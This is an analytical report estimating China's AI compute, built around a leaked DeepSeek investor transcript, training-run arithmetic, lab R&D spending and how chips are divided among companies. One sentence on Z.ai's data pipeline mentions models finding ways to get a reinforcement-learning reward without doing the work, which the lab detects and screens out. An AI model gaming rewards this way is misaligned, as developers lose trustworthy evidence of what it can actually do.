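### The leaked transcript

The most specific Chinese estimate of what a training run at the American labs' scale would need comes from a leak. Liang Wenfeng spent about four hours answering investors' questions online during DeepSeek's first outside funding round, apparently in May 2026. In July, an alleged transcript of the meeting spread on the Chinese internet as a PDF.

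DeepSeek has not confirmed that the document is genuine. Bloomberg could not verify it, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). But Fan and Li also report, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. This suggests that the meeting took place and that the leak contained at least some of what he said.

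The wording is less reliable than the general content. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that published a translation of selected answers, says it worked from an unofficial Chinese-language recording and warns of possible errors. Some passages look like speech-recognition errors. In one, an investor asks about a coding agent reaching the "MILES/office level", and Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the "MIS" one is not. The newsletter explains MILES and MIS as the name of DeepSeek's own training framework, but that makes little sense in context. The speakers probably meant Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models.

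An error of this kind could also change a number. In Chinese, 80 billion is "eight hundred" units of 100 million and 800 billion is "eight thousand", so one wrong syllable could turn the first into the second. News reports based on the leak already differ. According to Zhang, Liang said that the most advanced Chinese models have tens of billions of active parameters, while Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* says that DeepSeek can work with models that activate around 10 billion. Zhang's version must be closer, since V4-Pro has 49 billion.

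Liang also had reasons to emphasise compute. He was asking investors for money, and a shortage of chips is a more comfortable explanation for trailing the American labs than a shortage of talent or ideas. But his remarks weren't meant for the public or Washington, and investors who had just reviewed DeepSeek's accounts would have been hard to mislead about how many chips it had.

### A run at the scale Liang described

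Liang estimated that for a model with 800 billion active parameters, his figure for today's largest, training alone would take around 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s.

A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 50,000 of them equal 125,000 H100e, or 4.5 per cent of the central estimate of 2.8 million for China. The share would be 2.6 per cent if the national total were 4.8 million, the top of the range, and 6.9 per cent if it were 1.8 million, the bottom. Leaving the chips rented abroad out of the central estimate would also give 6.9 per cent.

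Liang's Ascend figure gives a similar result. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, so the 200,000 Ascends he said training would take equal about 100,000 H100e, or 3.6 per cent of the national total. However, Cunningham's estimates suggest that training would take at least twice as many Ascends as Liang said.

The estimate of 50,000 GB300s is plausible for a model of this size. Liang didn't give a token count, but with 50 trillion tokens the run would need 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much as K3. At 30 per cent MFU, the 50,000 GB300s (125,000 H100e) would finish in about 75 days, which is a normal length for a large run. With 35 trillion tokens it would take 52 days, and with 100 trillion about five months.

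This calculation also makes it unlikely that somebody misheard 80 billion as 800 billion. With 80 billion active parameters, the same chips would finish in about a week, so nobody would need 50,000 GB300s. Cunningham makes a similar point about K3, which such a cluster could in theory train in around five days. An investor's question in The Low Down's translation also refers to an American model with 800 billion active parameters.

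125,000 H100e is close to the 100,000 chips that CSIS gave for the leading American runs at the time, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a frontier-scale run. None of this shows that Liang is right about the size of his competitors' models.

The four runs compare as follows. The hours for V3 are the disclosed ones, and the others assume 30 per cent MFU.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100e-hours | Share of China's yearly chip-hours | H100e needed to finish in 90 days |
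| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | 0.01% | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9 million | 0.04% | 4,200 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 22 million | 0.09% | 10,000 |
| Liang's large model | 800 billion | 50 trillion (assumed) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 225 million | 0.9% | 104,000 |

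The largest run uses 125,000 H100e for 75 days, which is 4.5 per cent of the country's chips but only 0.9 per cent of its yearly chip-hours. The number of chips is the more useful measure for a lab, because a lab can't train a model by using every chip in the country for a few minutes a day.

One run would need only a small part of the total even under quite pessimistic assumptions. If MFU were only 15 per cent, failures wasted another 40 per cent of the running time, and China had only 1.8 million H100e, the largest run in the table would take about 750 million H100e-hours, less than 5 per cent of what the stock could provide in a year. But these shares treat all H100e as interchangeable, and many of China's chips are too slow or too scattered to be used in such a run.

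### DeepSeek's fleet

Liang's large model would need about six times DeepSeek's fleet of 20,000 H-series equivalents, which Digital Citizen takes to mean H100s. If DeepSeek used its entire fleet, leaving nothing for users or experiments, training would take about 15 months, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

It isn't clear whether the 20,000 includes the roughly 16,000 accelerators that Liang also said Huawei had allocated to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies these as Ascend 950s. Liang estimates that they are worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, or some 10,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's rating puts them at 8,000 H100e. If the 20,000 includes them, DeepSeek's other chips, presumably Nvidia's, are equal to only 10,000 to 12,000 H100e. If it doesn't, the whole fleet is closer to 30,000 H100e, and the large run would still need more than four times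 that.

The fleet is large enough for the models DeepSeek trains. At 30 per cent MFU, 20,000 H100e could pre-train V4-Pro in about 19 days. DeepSeek probably took longer, because most of its chips arrived in the two months before the meeting and it released a preview of V4 on 24 April. But an 800-billion model would need a run 25 times as large as V4-Pro's, and two more months of similar deliveries wouldn't make up the difference.

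Money may not be the main obstacle, although Liang said DeepSeek's new funding would not pay for training at that scale. The round raised $7.4 billion, or almost $150,000 for each of 50,000 GB300s. That is probably more than a GB300 costs at official prices, including its share of the servers and networking. Liang's remark makes more sense if he was also counting experiments and inference, or the prices DeepSeek would have to pay for chips that Nvidia may not sell to it. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", but buying a few thousand is much easier than buying 50,000.

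### How many chips China uses for training

A single training run uses little of the country's total compute, but China has many labs. ChinaTalk estimates that all their training requires 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 70 times its adjusted figure of 4.2 million for DeepSeek-V3.

That is 1.2 per cent of the chip-hours that 2.8 million H100e provide in a year. ChinaTalk's figure of 128,000 H100e for the training pool depends heavily on its assumption that the chips train for four months a year. If labs kept the chips training all year, 43,000 would be enough.

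The 128,000 chips that China uses for training are 4.6 per cent of the national total of 2.8 million, but 23 per cent of the 558,000 that ChinaTalk estimates are needed for the workloads it could identify.

The difference comes from the 2.2 million chips that ChinaTalk adds for idle hardware. The 4.6 per cent figure is right only if none of these chips are for training. Some surely are, because ChinaTalk lists training hardware sitting idle between runs as one reason for the addition. If the idle chips were divided in the same proportion as the working ones, training would have 640,000 H100e, or 23 per cent of the total. ChinaTalk's numbers are therefore compatible with any share from about 5 to 23 per cent.

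The estimate may also be too low for 2026 because it starts from V3, a 2024 model. V4-Pro's pre-training takes about 9 million H100e-hours at 30 per cent MFU, more than twice ChinaTalk's adjusted figure for V3. If everything else in the estimate grew in proportion, Chinese labs would need about 280,000 H100e for training, or 10 per cent of the national total. Starting from K3 instead, they would need nearly 700,000, or 24 per cent. The K3 figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since few of the twenty organisations in ChinaTalk's estimate train models that large, let alone several times a year. Still, ChinaTalk's projections for the end of 2026 hold training compute flat while inference grows between two and ten times, and the flat figure is hard to defend given the growth from V3 to V4-Pro and K3.

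A run of the size Liang described would take nearly all of ChinaTalk's training pool, 125,000 of 128,000 H100e, for two and a half months. It would use 225 million chip-hours, three-quarters of what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese labs together use for training in a year. Even if the pool were twice as large, the run would need about half of it. China could therefore supply the chips for such a run from its national total, but only if other labs gave up much of their training for a few months or chips were moved from inference to training.

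## Experiments and other research computing before the final run

AI labs use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. At the three companies for which estimates exist, final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of the total. A lab preparing a run on 125,000 H100e might therefore use four to ten times as many chip-hours in total as the run itself, though it wouldn't need four to ten times as many chips.

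### What labs compute before a final run

Labs try out ideas on small models first because discovering a bad design halfway through a final run is expensive. They then train a series of larger models and use the trend to predict how the full-size one will perform. These scaling experiments also help a lab choose between a bigger model and more training data. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) cites the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters.

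Small tests can together use more compute than the final run. If each test takes 1 per cent of the final run's compute, 300 tests take as much as three final runs.

Labs also use a lot of compute to produce training material. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, has one model write solutions while another reviews and tests them, and keeps only the data that passes. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, Z.ai uses AI agents to turn work that would take senior engineers several days into practice tasks. Other agents check that each task can be solved, and further attempts at the tasks reveal ways to get the reward without doing the work. All of this is inference, but it counts as research compute because it doesn't serve customers.

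Some training runs fail, and some produce models that the lab never releases. It can also be hard to distinguish a final run from an experiment. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 with a month of additional reinforcement learning and other post-training, keeping the same size and architecture as GLM-5.2. The new model completed over 50 per cent more tasks than GLM-5.2 in the company's own coding test. The same month of computing would have been a failed experiment if the result had been disappointing.

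### Epoch AI's comparison

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings disclosed how much they had spent on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models that the companies released. Denain and Wu wrote it for Epoch AI, which had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

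They took the FLOP for most models from Epoch AI's database, converted them to H800 chip-hours with the formula given earlier, and multiplied by a price per chip-hour. For pre-training, they assumed an MFU of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They drew 50,000 random combinations of MFU and price from these ranges and applied each combination to every model, since both depend largely on market conditions. They included post-training in final runs, and counted a base model only once even if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

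Because labs pay for research before they release the results, Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Multiplier |
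| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |

The multiplier is total research spending per dollar spent on final runs, calculated as 100 per cent divided by the share in the fourth column.

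### How reliable the shares are

The estimated cost of a final run is almost five times as high at an assumed 15 per cent MFU and $3.00 per hour as at 35 per cent and $1.50. The article's MFU range for pre-training centres on about 23 per cent, lower than the 30 per cent assumed above for the 125,000-chip run. If MiniMax and Z.ai achieved 30 per cent, their final runs would have cost less than estimated, and their multipliers would be about 6 and 11. The article also gives two MFU ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

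MiniMax's share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated a cost of $18 million, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $51 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If the estimates for the other models are held at their medians, that range puts MiniMax's share between about 16 and 48 per cent. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is a lower bound because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments.

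Z.ai's share is probably lower than 12.3 per cent, because the $216 million covers only fees for outside computing services and Z.ai also used its own hardware. Z.ai, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology, reported in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that in 2024 it mostly leased its computing equipment and recorded the cost as capital expenditure. That expenditure came to RMB 462 million, or about $64 million. Adding all of it to the research total would lower the share to 9.5 per cent.

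The fee total may also be too low. GF Securities' *智谱（02513.HK）* (2026) puts Z.ai's computing fees for the first half of 2025 at RMB 1.15 billion (about $160 million), which leaves only $56 million of the total for the second half of 2024. If computing took the same share of R&D spending in 2024 as in early 2025, and Z.ai spent evenly through the year, the correct total would be about $270 million and the share about 10 per cent.

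Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so their share of FLOP is smaller than their share of spending. But spending is the better measure of how many chips China needs, because a chip that sits idle while an engineer fixes a bug is still unavailable to anyone else.

### Whether followers can skip the experiments

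A lab behind the frontier should in theory need fewer experiments, because others have already found what works. It can read their papers, hear rumours, study how their models behave or train on their outputs (distillation). Followers should then use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than leaders do.

MiniMax fits this prediction, with more than twice OpenAI's share. It also appears to have copied more than most, since Anthropic says it collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. But much of the gap between its share and OpenAI's comes from Hailuo 02, the video model whose training cost is highly uncertain.

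Z.ai doesn't fit this pattern, because its share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's and the corrections above would remove the difference. It may have learned from the leaders too, since one of its models, GLM-5, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence, because the behavior could come from AI-written text on the web. They conclude that three companies are too few to settle whether followers need fewer experiments.

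Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues more firmly that copying doesn't remove the cost of experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final runs. It adds that leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models, and that researchers move in both directions.

However, the shares don't measure how much followers save. If copying halves both a lab's experiments and the size of its final run, the share stays the same while the total halves. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did. Their models were also weaker, so the gap doesn't measure the savings from copying, but those savings could still be large. The evidence shows that followers still run many experiments, but not that a Chinese lab would need as many as OpenAI to reach the same result.

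### Newer company filings

Both Chinese companies have published results since the study. These show R&D spending growing, but neither company separates spending on final runs from spending on experiments. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports R&D spending of $297 million, more than double the figure a year earlier, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives $253 million for all of 2025. Z.ai spent RMB 2.13 billion ($317 million) on R&D in the first half of 2026, a third more than a year earlier.

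Subtracting the pay of all employees, including those outside research, from this leaves $228 million for MiniMax and $245 million for Z.ai as rough estimates of what they spent on compute. For Z.ai in the first half of 2025, the same method gives RMB 1.10 billion, close to the RMB 1.15 billion in computing fees that GF Securities reports. So MiniMax probably spent more on research compute in six months of 2026 than the $141 million it spent in the whole year that Denain and Wu studied. Z.ai's $245 million is slightly less than the corrected total of about $270 million for its year.

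Z.ai also disclosed enough to estimate the cost of one new run. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 18 billion active parameters, and the company describes its training data as "30T-scale", presumably about 30 trillion tokens. The six-FLOP rule gives 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. With Denain and Wu's MFU and prices, that would cost between $4 million and $18 million, or 2 to 7 per cent of the $245 million. This suggests that one pre-training run is still a small part of the budget, but it isn't a new estimate of the final-run share because it leaves out post-training and the larger GLM-5 models.

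A fourth company, Moonshot AI, may soon provide better data. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* relays a Chinese press report that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, has applied to list its shares. The prospectus could show how much the company spent on research compute.

### Applying the multiplier

The table applies multipliers of 4 and 10 to the 125,000 H100e run.

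| | Final run only | Multiplier of 4 | Multiplier of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 225 million | 900 million | 2.25 billion |
| Share of China's yearly chip-hours | 0.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| Time needed on 125,000 H100e | 75 days | 300 days | 750 days |
| H100e needed to finish within a year | 125,000 | 125,000 | 257,000 |

The multiplier comes from a year's spending, so it applies to chip-hours, not to the number of chips. A multiplier of 10 therefore doesn't mean that the lab needs 1.25 million chips, because the same chips can run experiments before they start on the final run. With a multiplier of 4, a lab with 125,000 H100e could spend 225 days on experiments and 75 on the final run, finishing within a year without extra chips. With a multiplier of 10, the experiments alone would take 675 days. To finish within a year, the lab would need about twice as many chips, and would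 use the additional ones for experiments during the final run.

The higher multiplier is probably more realistic for a run of this size. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the final run would cost between $340 million and $675 million, close to the $480 million that OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai worked on a much smaller scale. A Chinese lab could learn from what OpenAI has already tried, though, so it might need fewer experiments. The multiplier applies to all of a lab's final runs together, so a lab that released several other models in the same year would need more compute.

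With a multiplier of 10, the research would cost $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. That would be much of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised, which helps explain why Liang said the money wouldn't pay for training at this scale.

Research compute also helps explain why labs with much smaller models complain of shortages. The earlier estimate for Kimi K3's final run was 47 days on Moonshot's 20,000 Hopper chips. With a multiplier of 4 to 10, all the research would take six to fifteen months on those chips, leaving none for users. Moonshot apparently had other chips too, but a company in that position could easily be short of compute even though its final runs use less than a thousandth of the national total.

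OpenAI's spending in 2025 suggests that frontier research now takes even more compute than the table shows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's cloud computing bill that year at $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that about half of its compute went to R&D. At the same prices per chip-hour, $8 billion would pay for 310,000 to 620,000 H100e running all year, or 11 to 22 per cent of China's 2.8 million. One Chinese lab could have that much if others gave up enough chips. Three labs doing research on that scale would need between a third and two-thirds of the national total, not counting the chips they need to serve users.

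## How China's compute is divided among companies and uses

Most of China's AI chips are used to answer users' requests or rank videos and products, or they sit idle. Perhaps 5 to 23 per cent are for training, and about twenty organisations share them. If one lab received 5 per cent of the non-training chips, its largest training run would speed up far more than if the national total rose by 10 per cent and each lab kept its present share. But other users want those chips, and nobody in China appears to be gathering them on that scale.

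### What the chips do

ChinaTalk's demand estimate gives a detailed, if rough, breakdown of the chips running inference at any moment:

| Use | H100e at work | Share of inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business customers | 50,000 | 21% |
| Surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 | 19% |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 13% |
| Occasional chatbot users | 1,000 | Under 1% |
| Everything else | 111,000 | 47% |
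| Total | 237,000 | 100% |

The "everything else" row is the total minus the other rows. It includes the compute used to serve 175 to 240 million regular users of AI services, run video generators such as Kling and Seedance, and process foreign customers' requests on Chinese servers.

A frontier lab couldn't use all of this hardware even if the government handed it over. Much of the computing for video and product recommendations runs on specialised chips or on devices outside data centres, and the 30,000 H100e figure converts that work into H100 equivalents. Surveillance is similar in that chips near China's 600 to 700 million cameras may do the first stage of detection, leaving data-centre chips to match people across cameras.

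Some uses would also be more expensive to give up than others. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report hearing from Chinese companies at an AI conference in Shanghai that Chinese customers pay for video generation but very little for chatbots and other text services, and that labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. A company that moved chips from free chatbots to training would lose users but little revenue. Taking chips from video generation or foreign customers would cut revenue that helps pay for training.

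### Too many labs

No public list shows how many chips each Chinese company has, but official filings show how many organisations build models, because developers must register public-facing AI models with regulators before launch. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, and found that private companies dominate both developing and using models. State-owned companies are becoming more active but have made far fewer filings. Five provinces account for over 80 per cent of the models.

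Local governments encourage this dispersion by competing for AI companies with cash and vouchers for computing time. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan, about $7 million, for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 3,300 times that many, so models far below the frontier can qualify. But the filings are weak evidence about chips, because they don't record compute and they leave out military and internal systems. A thousand small models could also easily need less hardware than one large one.

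Liang Wenfeng thinks China has far too many companies building foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. "Resources are spread thin, which is somewhat wasteful," he told DeepSeek's investors, according to a translation in Momentum Works' newsletter, The Low Down. He said only about three American companies do this work, and he expects three or four serious competitors to remain in China. He presumably counts DeepSeek among them, so he has an interest in this view. But the field does seem to be shrinking. Graylin and colleagues report that exhibitors showed more than 100 models at the Shanghai conference in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

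Mergers between labs would avoid some duplicated work, but they wouldn't free enough chips, because one run of the size Liang described would take nearly all of the training pool ChinaTalk estimated. A lab that wanted more would have to use chips that are now running inference or sitting idle.

### Who gets Huawei's chips

Huawei can't make enough of its newest chips, so it has to choose between customers. Liang said that Huawei had allocated about 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek and more than 100,000 to the large internet companies, which ChinaTalk thinks meant ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It isn't clear whether he meant 100,000 each or in total. He also said that these companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can get some restricted chips elsewhere, and that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic alternative to Nvidia.

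If each chip is worth half an H100, DeepSeek's allocation is worth about 8,000 H100e and the internet companies' at least 50,000. Both are small compared with the 750,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei aims to ship in 2026, according to Domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*. Either Huawei has many other customers, or it hadn't yet secured the capacity to make that many chips when Liang spoke. Demand was strong. In April 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all approached Huawei about new orders after DeepSeek released V4, and that cloud companies and firms that rent out chips were also trying to buy them.

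TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek has since made plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, a newer Huawei chip, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. They would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100e, four times the computing power DeepSeek had in May. The cluster would be one of the largest concentrations of Huawei chips anywhere, but DeepSeek intends to use it for inference and has no current plans to train on it. The new chips could still help with training indirectly if they took over serving users and freed DeepSeek's Nvidia chips.

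Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* reports that memory shortages could limit Huawei's output of 950DT chips to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, for all customers, and that filling DeepSeek's order may take more than a year. DeepSeek has reportedly asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to deliver faster.

### How American labs compare

The compute gap between leading American and Chinese labs is much wider than the gap between the two countries' totals. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026 that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

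Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are broadly consistent with that:

| Lab | H100e | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | A little under 2 million | Slightly under half of Google's working chips; a rough guess |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Disclosed power capacity of its data centres |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Known sites and a leaked comparison with OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Roughly 1 million | About half of Meta's own chips; a rough guess |
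| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its two large sites in Memphis |
| DeepSeek (May 2026) | 20,000 | Liang's remarks to investors |

OpenAI had 85 times as much compute as DeepSeek. The United States has about five times as much compute as China, and the remaining factor of about seventeen comes from DeepSeek's smaller share of its country's total. OpenAI's fleet equals about 12 per cent of the American total, while DeepSeek's is 0.7 per cent of China's.

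DeepSeek is an extreme case, since ByteDance and Alibaba almost certainly have far more chips. If Alibaba's lab had a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the upper end of what Lin described, it would have 170,000 H100e, or 6 per cent of China's total. Its smaller share of the national total would then explain only a factor of two in the tenfold gap with OpenAI, and the size of China's total would matter more than how it is divided. Firmer figures for the big Chinese companies would help settle this, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a newer dataset on how much compute each lab uses, whoever owns the chips, covers only American developers so far. It lists the five American labs in the table as having the most compute in the world, which implies that no Chinese lab has more than xAI.

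Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That fits ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, but not the 2.8 million that includes chips rented abroad.

American frontier labs don't use most of their country's chips either. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs together had less than half of the world's compute. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs many chips to choose posts and advertisements. A low share for frontier labs is therefore normal and doesn't on its own show that China is wasting chips. However, the American labs can expand by taking over chips from other users, even rivals, if they pay enough. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100e, and part of another site for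 up to $15 billion a year. Moonshot's access to some 20,000 of Alibaba's chips is a smaller Chinese example.

### The argument for concentration

CSIS holds that China needs only one lab with enough chips for frontier training. It thinks China can probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips and later match American clusters of 300,000 to 1 million.

The first part of this is plausible, since 100,000 H100e is under 4 per cent of the national total. The second part depends on how one counts the chips. CSIS estimates that China had about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones, but 1.9 million of these are H20s and similar models, and another 1.9 million are Huawei's. ChinaTalk counts less than 1.4 million H100e in legal imports and Chinese-made chips. A cluster of 500,000 to 1 million H100e would need 28 to 56 per cent of all the compute inside China, including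 smuggled chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a full national effort by China in its scenario of AI development up to 2028. China holds 15 per cent of the world's compute and begins in 2026 to move two-thirds of it into a single project. According to the group's *Why America Wins*, Google had about 15 per cent of the world's compute when it was written, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. A Chinese project with 10 per cent would therefore be close to the American leader, which the group expected to have 15 to 20 per cent by 2026 or 2027. In the scenario, China still stays three to six months behind.

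DeepSeek's 20,000 H100e is now only 0.1 per cent of a world total of 20 million, a much smaller share than the scenario assumed. CSIS concludes that concentrating compute lets China match American training runs for some years, while the AI Futures Project concludes that it narrows the gap but can't close it, because the national total limits how much there is to concentrate. Both can be right, since CSIS is considering individual runs and the AI Futures Project is considering a long race in which research compute also counts.

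Two-thirds of China's compute would be about 1.9 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is also slightly more than all the chips inside China, so a pool of that size would have to include chips owned by foreign cloud companies, and Beijing can't requisition those chips.

### Who could pool the chips

The Communist Party has a body that might give such an order. CSIS points to the Central Science and Technology Commission, set up in 2023 and led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Ding also heads the group that oversees semiconductor policy, approves mergers and directs research money to private companies. These powers would let him favour one lab. Making ByteDance or Alibaba hand over working data centres would be much more drastic, and CSIS gives no example of the commission doing anything like it.

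The government has been building a National Unified Computing Power Network since 2022 to share computing capacity across the country. CSIS calls it China's most ambitious attempt at centralisation. But at the end of 2025, the state's monitoring system could direct work to only 96 EFLOPS, or about 97,000 H100e. That is less than one frontier-scale run would need, and the chips are presumably spread across many sites.

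Ownership doesn't give the state much control over DeepSeek either. Graylin and colleagues describe the company as partly state-owned, but TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reports that the national AI fund contributed only 1 billion of the 50 billion yuan. At the reported valuation of more than $50 billion, that would buy less than 0.3 per cent of the company. Liang put in 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion, and the terms keep Liang in control.

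It would be more practical for officials to influence which customers Huawei supplies first. Huawei has prioritised national needs before, when US sanctions made its chips scarce in 2019. Sun (2025) quotes the Huawei executive Eric Xu as saying that the company "didn't dare" sell its few Ascend 910s to internet companies and kept them for key national industries. If officials did press Huawei to serve DeepSeek first, as DeepSeek has reportedly asked, they could build up one lab without taking chips from existing data centres, though other customers would wait longer.

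CSIS warns that China might hide a large cluster, for example in industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips is conceivable. The pool of chips in the AI Futures Project's scenario would be much harder to hide, because creating it would take most of the country's chips from companies that now use them. The concentration of compute visible so far comes mainly from companies renting chips to each other, investing in each other and leaving the market.

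### More chips or a different division

Suppose a lab has 20,000 H100e, as DeepSeek did in May, and wants to do the run that Liang described, which takes 225 million chip-hours. Of China's 2.8 million H100e, 128,000 are for training. The table compares several ways of giving the lab more chips, on the generous assumption that all the chips could work together.

| Change | H100e at the lab | Time for the run |
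| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20,000 | 469 days |
| 10% more chips nationally, same shares as before | 22,000 | 426 days |
| 5% of China's inference chips move to the lab | 42,000 | 225 days |
| 5% of all chips outside training move to the lab | 154,000 | 61 days |
| 10% more chips nationally, all for the lab | 300,000 | 31 days |

With 10 per cent more chips nationally, the lab gains 2,000 H100e and finishes six weeks earlier, but the run still takes 14 months. Moving 5 per cent of the non-training chips to the lab gives it 134,000 more H100e and cuts the run to two months. For this lab and this run, the division of the chips matters more than a small change in the total. But the lab would finish fastest if it received all the additional chips, and no other user would lose any.

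The two rows with 5 per cent differ because most of the 2.67 million chips aren't part of ChinaTalk's inference estimate. ChinaTalk counts only 431,000 H100e as installed for inference and treats another 2.2 million as idle. If the lab could take all 134,000 from the idle chips, other users would lose little. If it had to take them from the chips installed for inference, it would need 31 per cent of those, roughly as much as recommendation systems, surveillance, military and industrial uses combined, going by ChinaTalk's figures.

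The lab would also need the chips for longer than two months. If the experiments and the final run together take 4 to 10 times the compute of the final run alone, they would occupy 154,000 H100e for 8 to 20 months. Liang similarly told investors that it would be possible to force through a run of that size, but not to do enough research beforehand.

### Competition for the same chips

China may have no chips to spare even though only a small share is used for training. If other users will pay for every available chip, a lab that wants more has to outbid them, and the price depends on the national supply. A larger supply could then lower rents, so each lab could afford more chips without anyone reallocating them. The second row of the table leaves out this effect because it holds the lab's share fixed.

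Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI caused much of the increase by renting so many chips. The figure covers the whole industry rather than China alone, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. At the rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a rise of that size would add $100 million to $200 million to the cost of the 225-million-hour run.

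Training on chips that a lab already owns still costs it the revenue those chips could earn from customers. Liang said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. On that basis, using a chip for 75 days of training costs a quarter of its purchase price in lost sales, provided enough customers are waiting, as they often are. For example, Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers after it released Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

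However, the chip shortage at ByteDance's and Tencent's labs comes partly from the companies' own priorities. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at the AGI-Next summit that China needed to put more resources into fundamental research instead of deployment, eWeek reports. ByteDance and Tencent could probably give their labs many more chips if they accepted slower growth in their AI services. They haven't done so, which suggests that they value the services more, at least for now.

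### Idle chips and predictions of a surplus

Idle chips would weaken this reply, because a lab could use them without outbidding an existing user. The lab in the example would need only about 6 per cent of the 2.2 million chips that ChinaTalk adds for idleness to get its 134,000.

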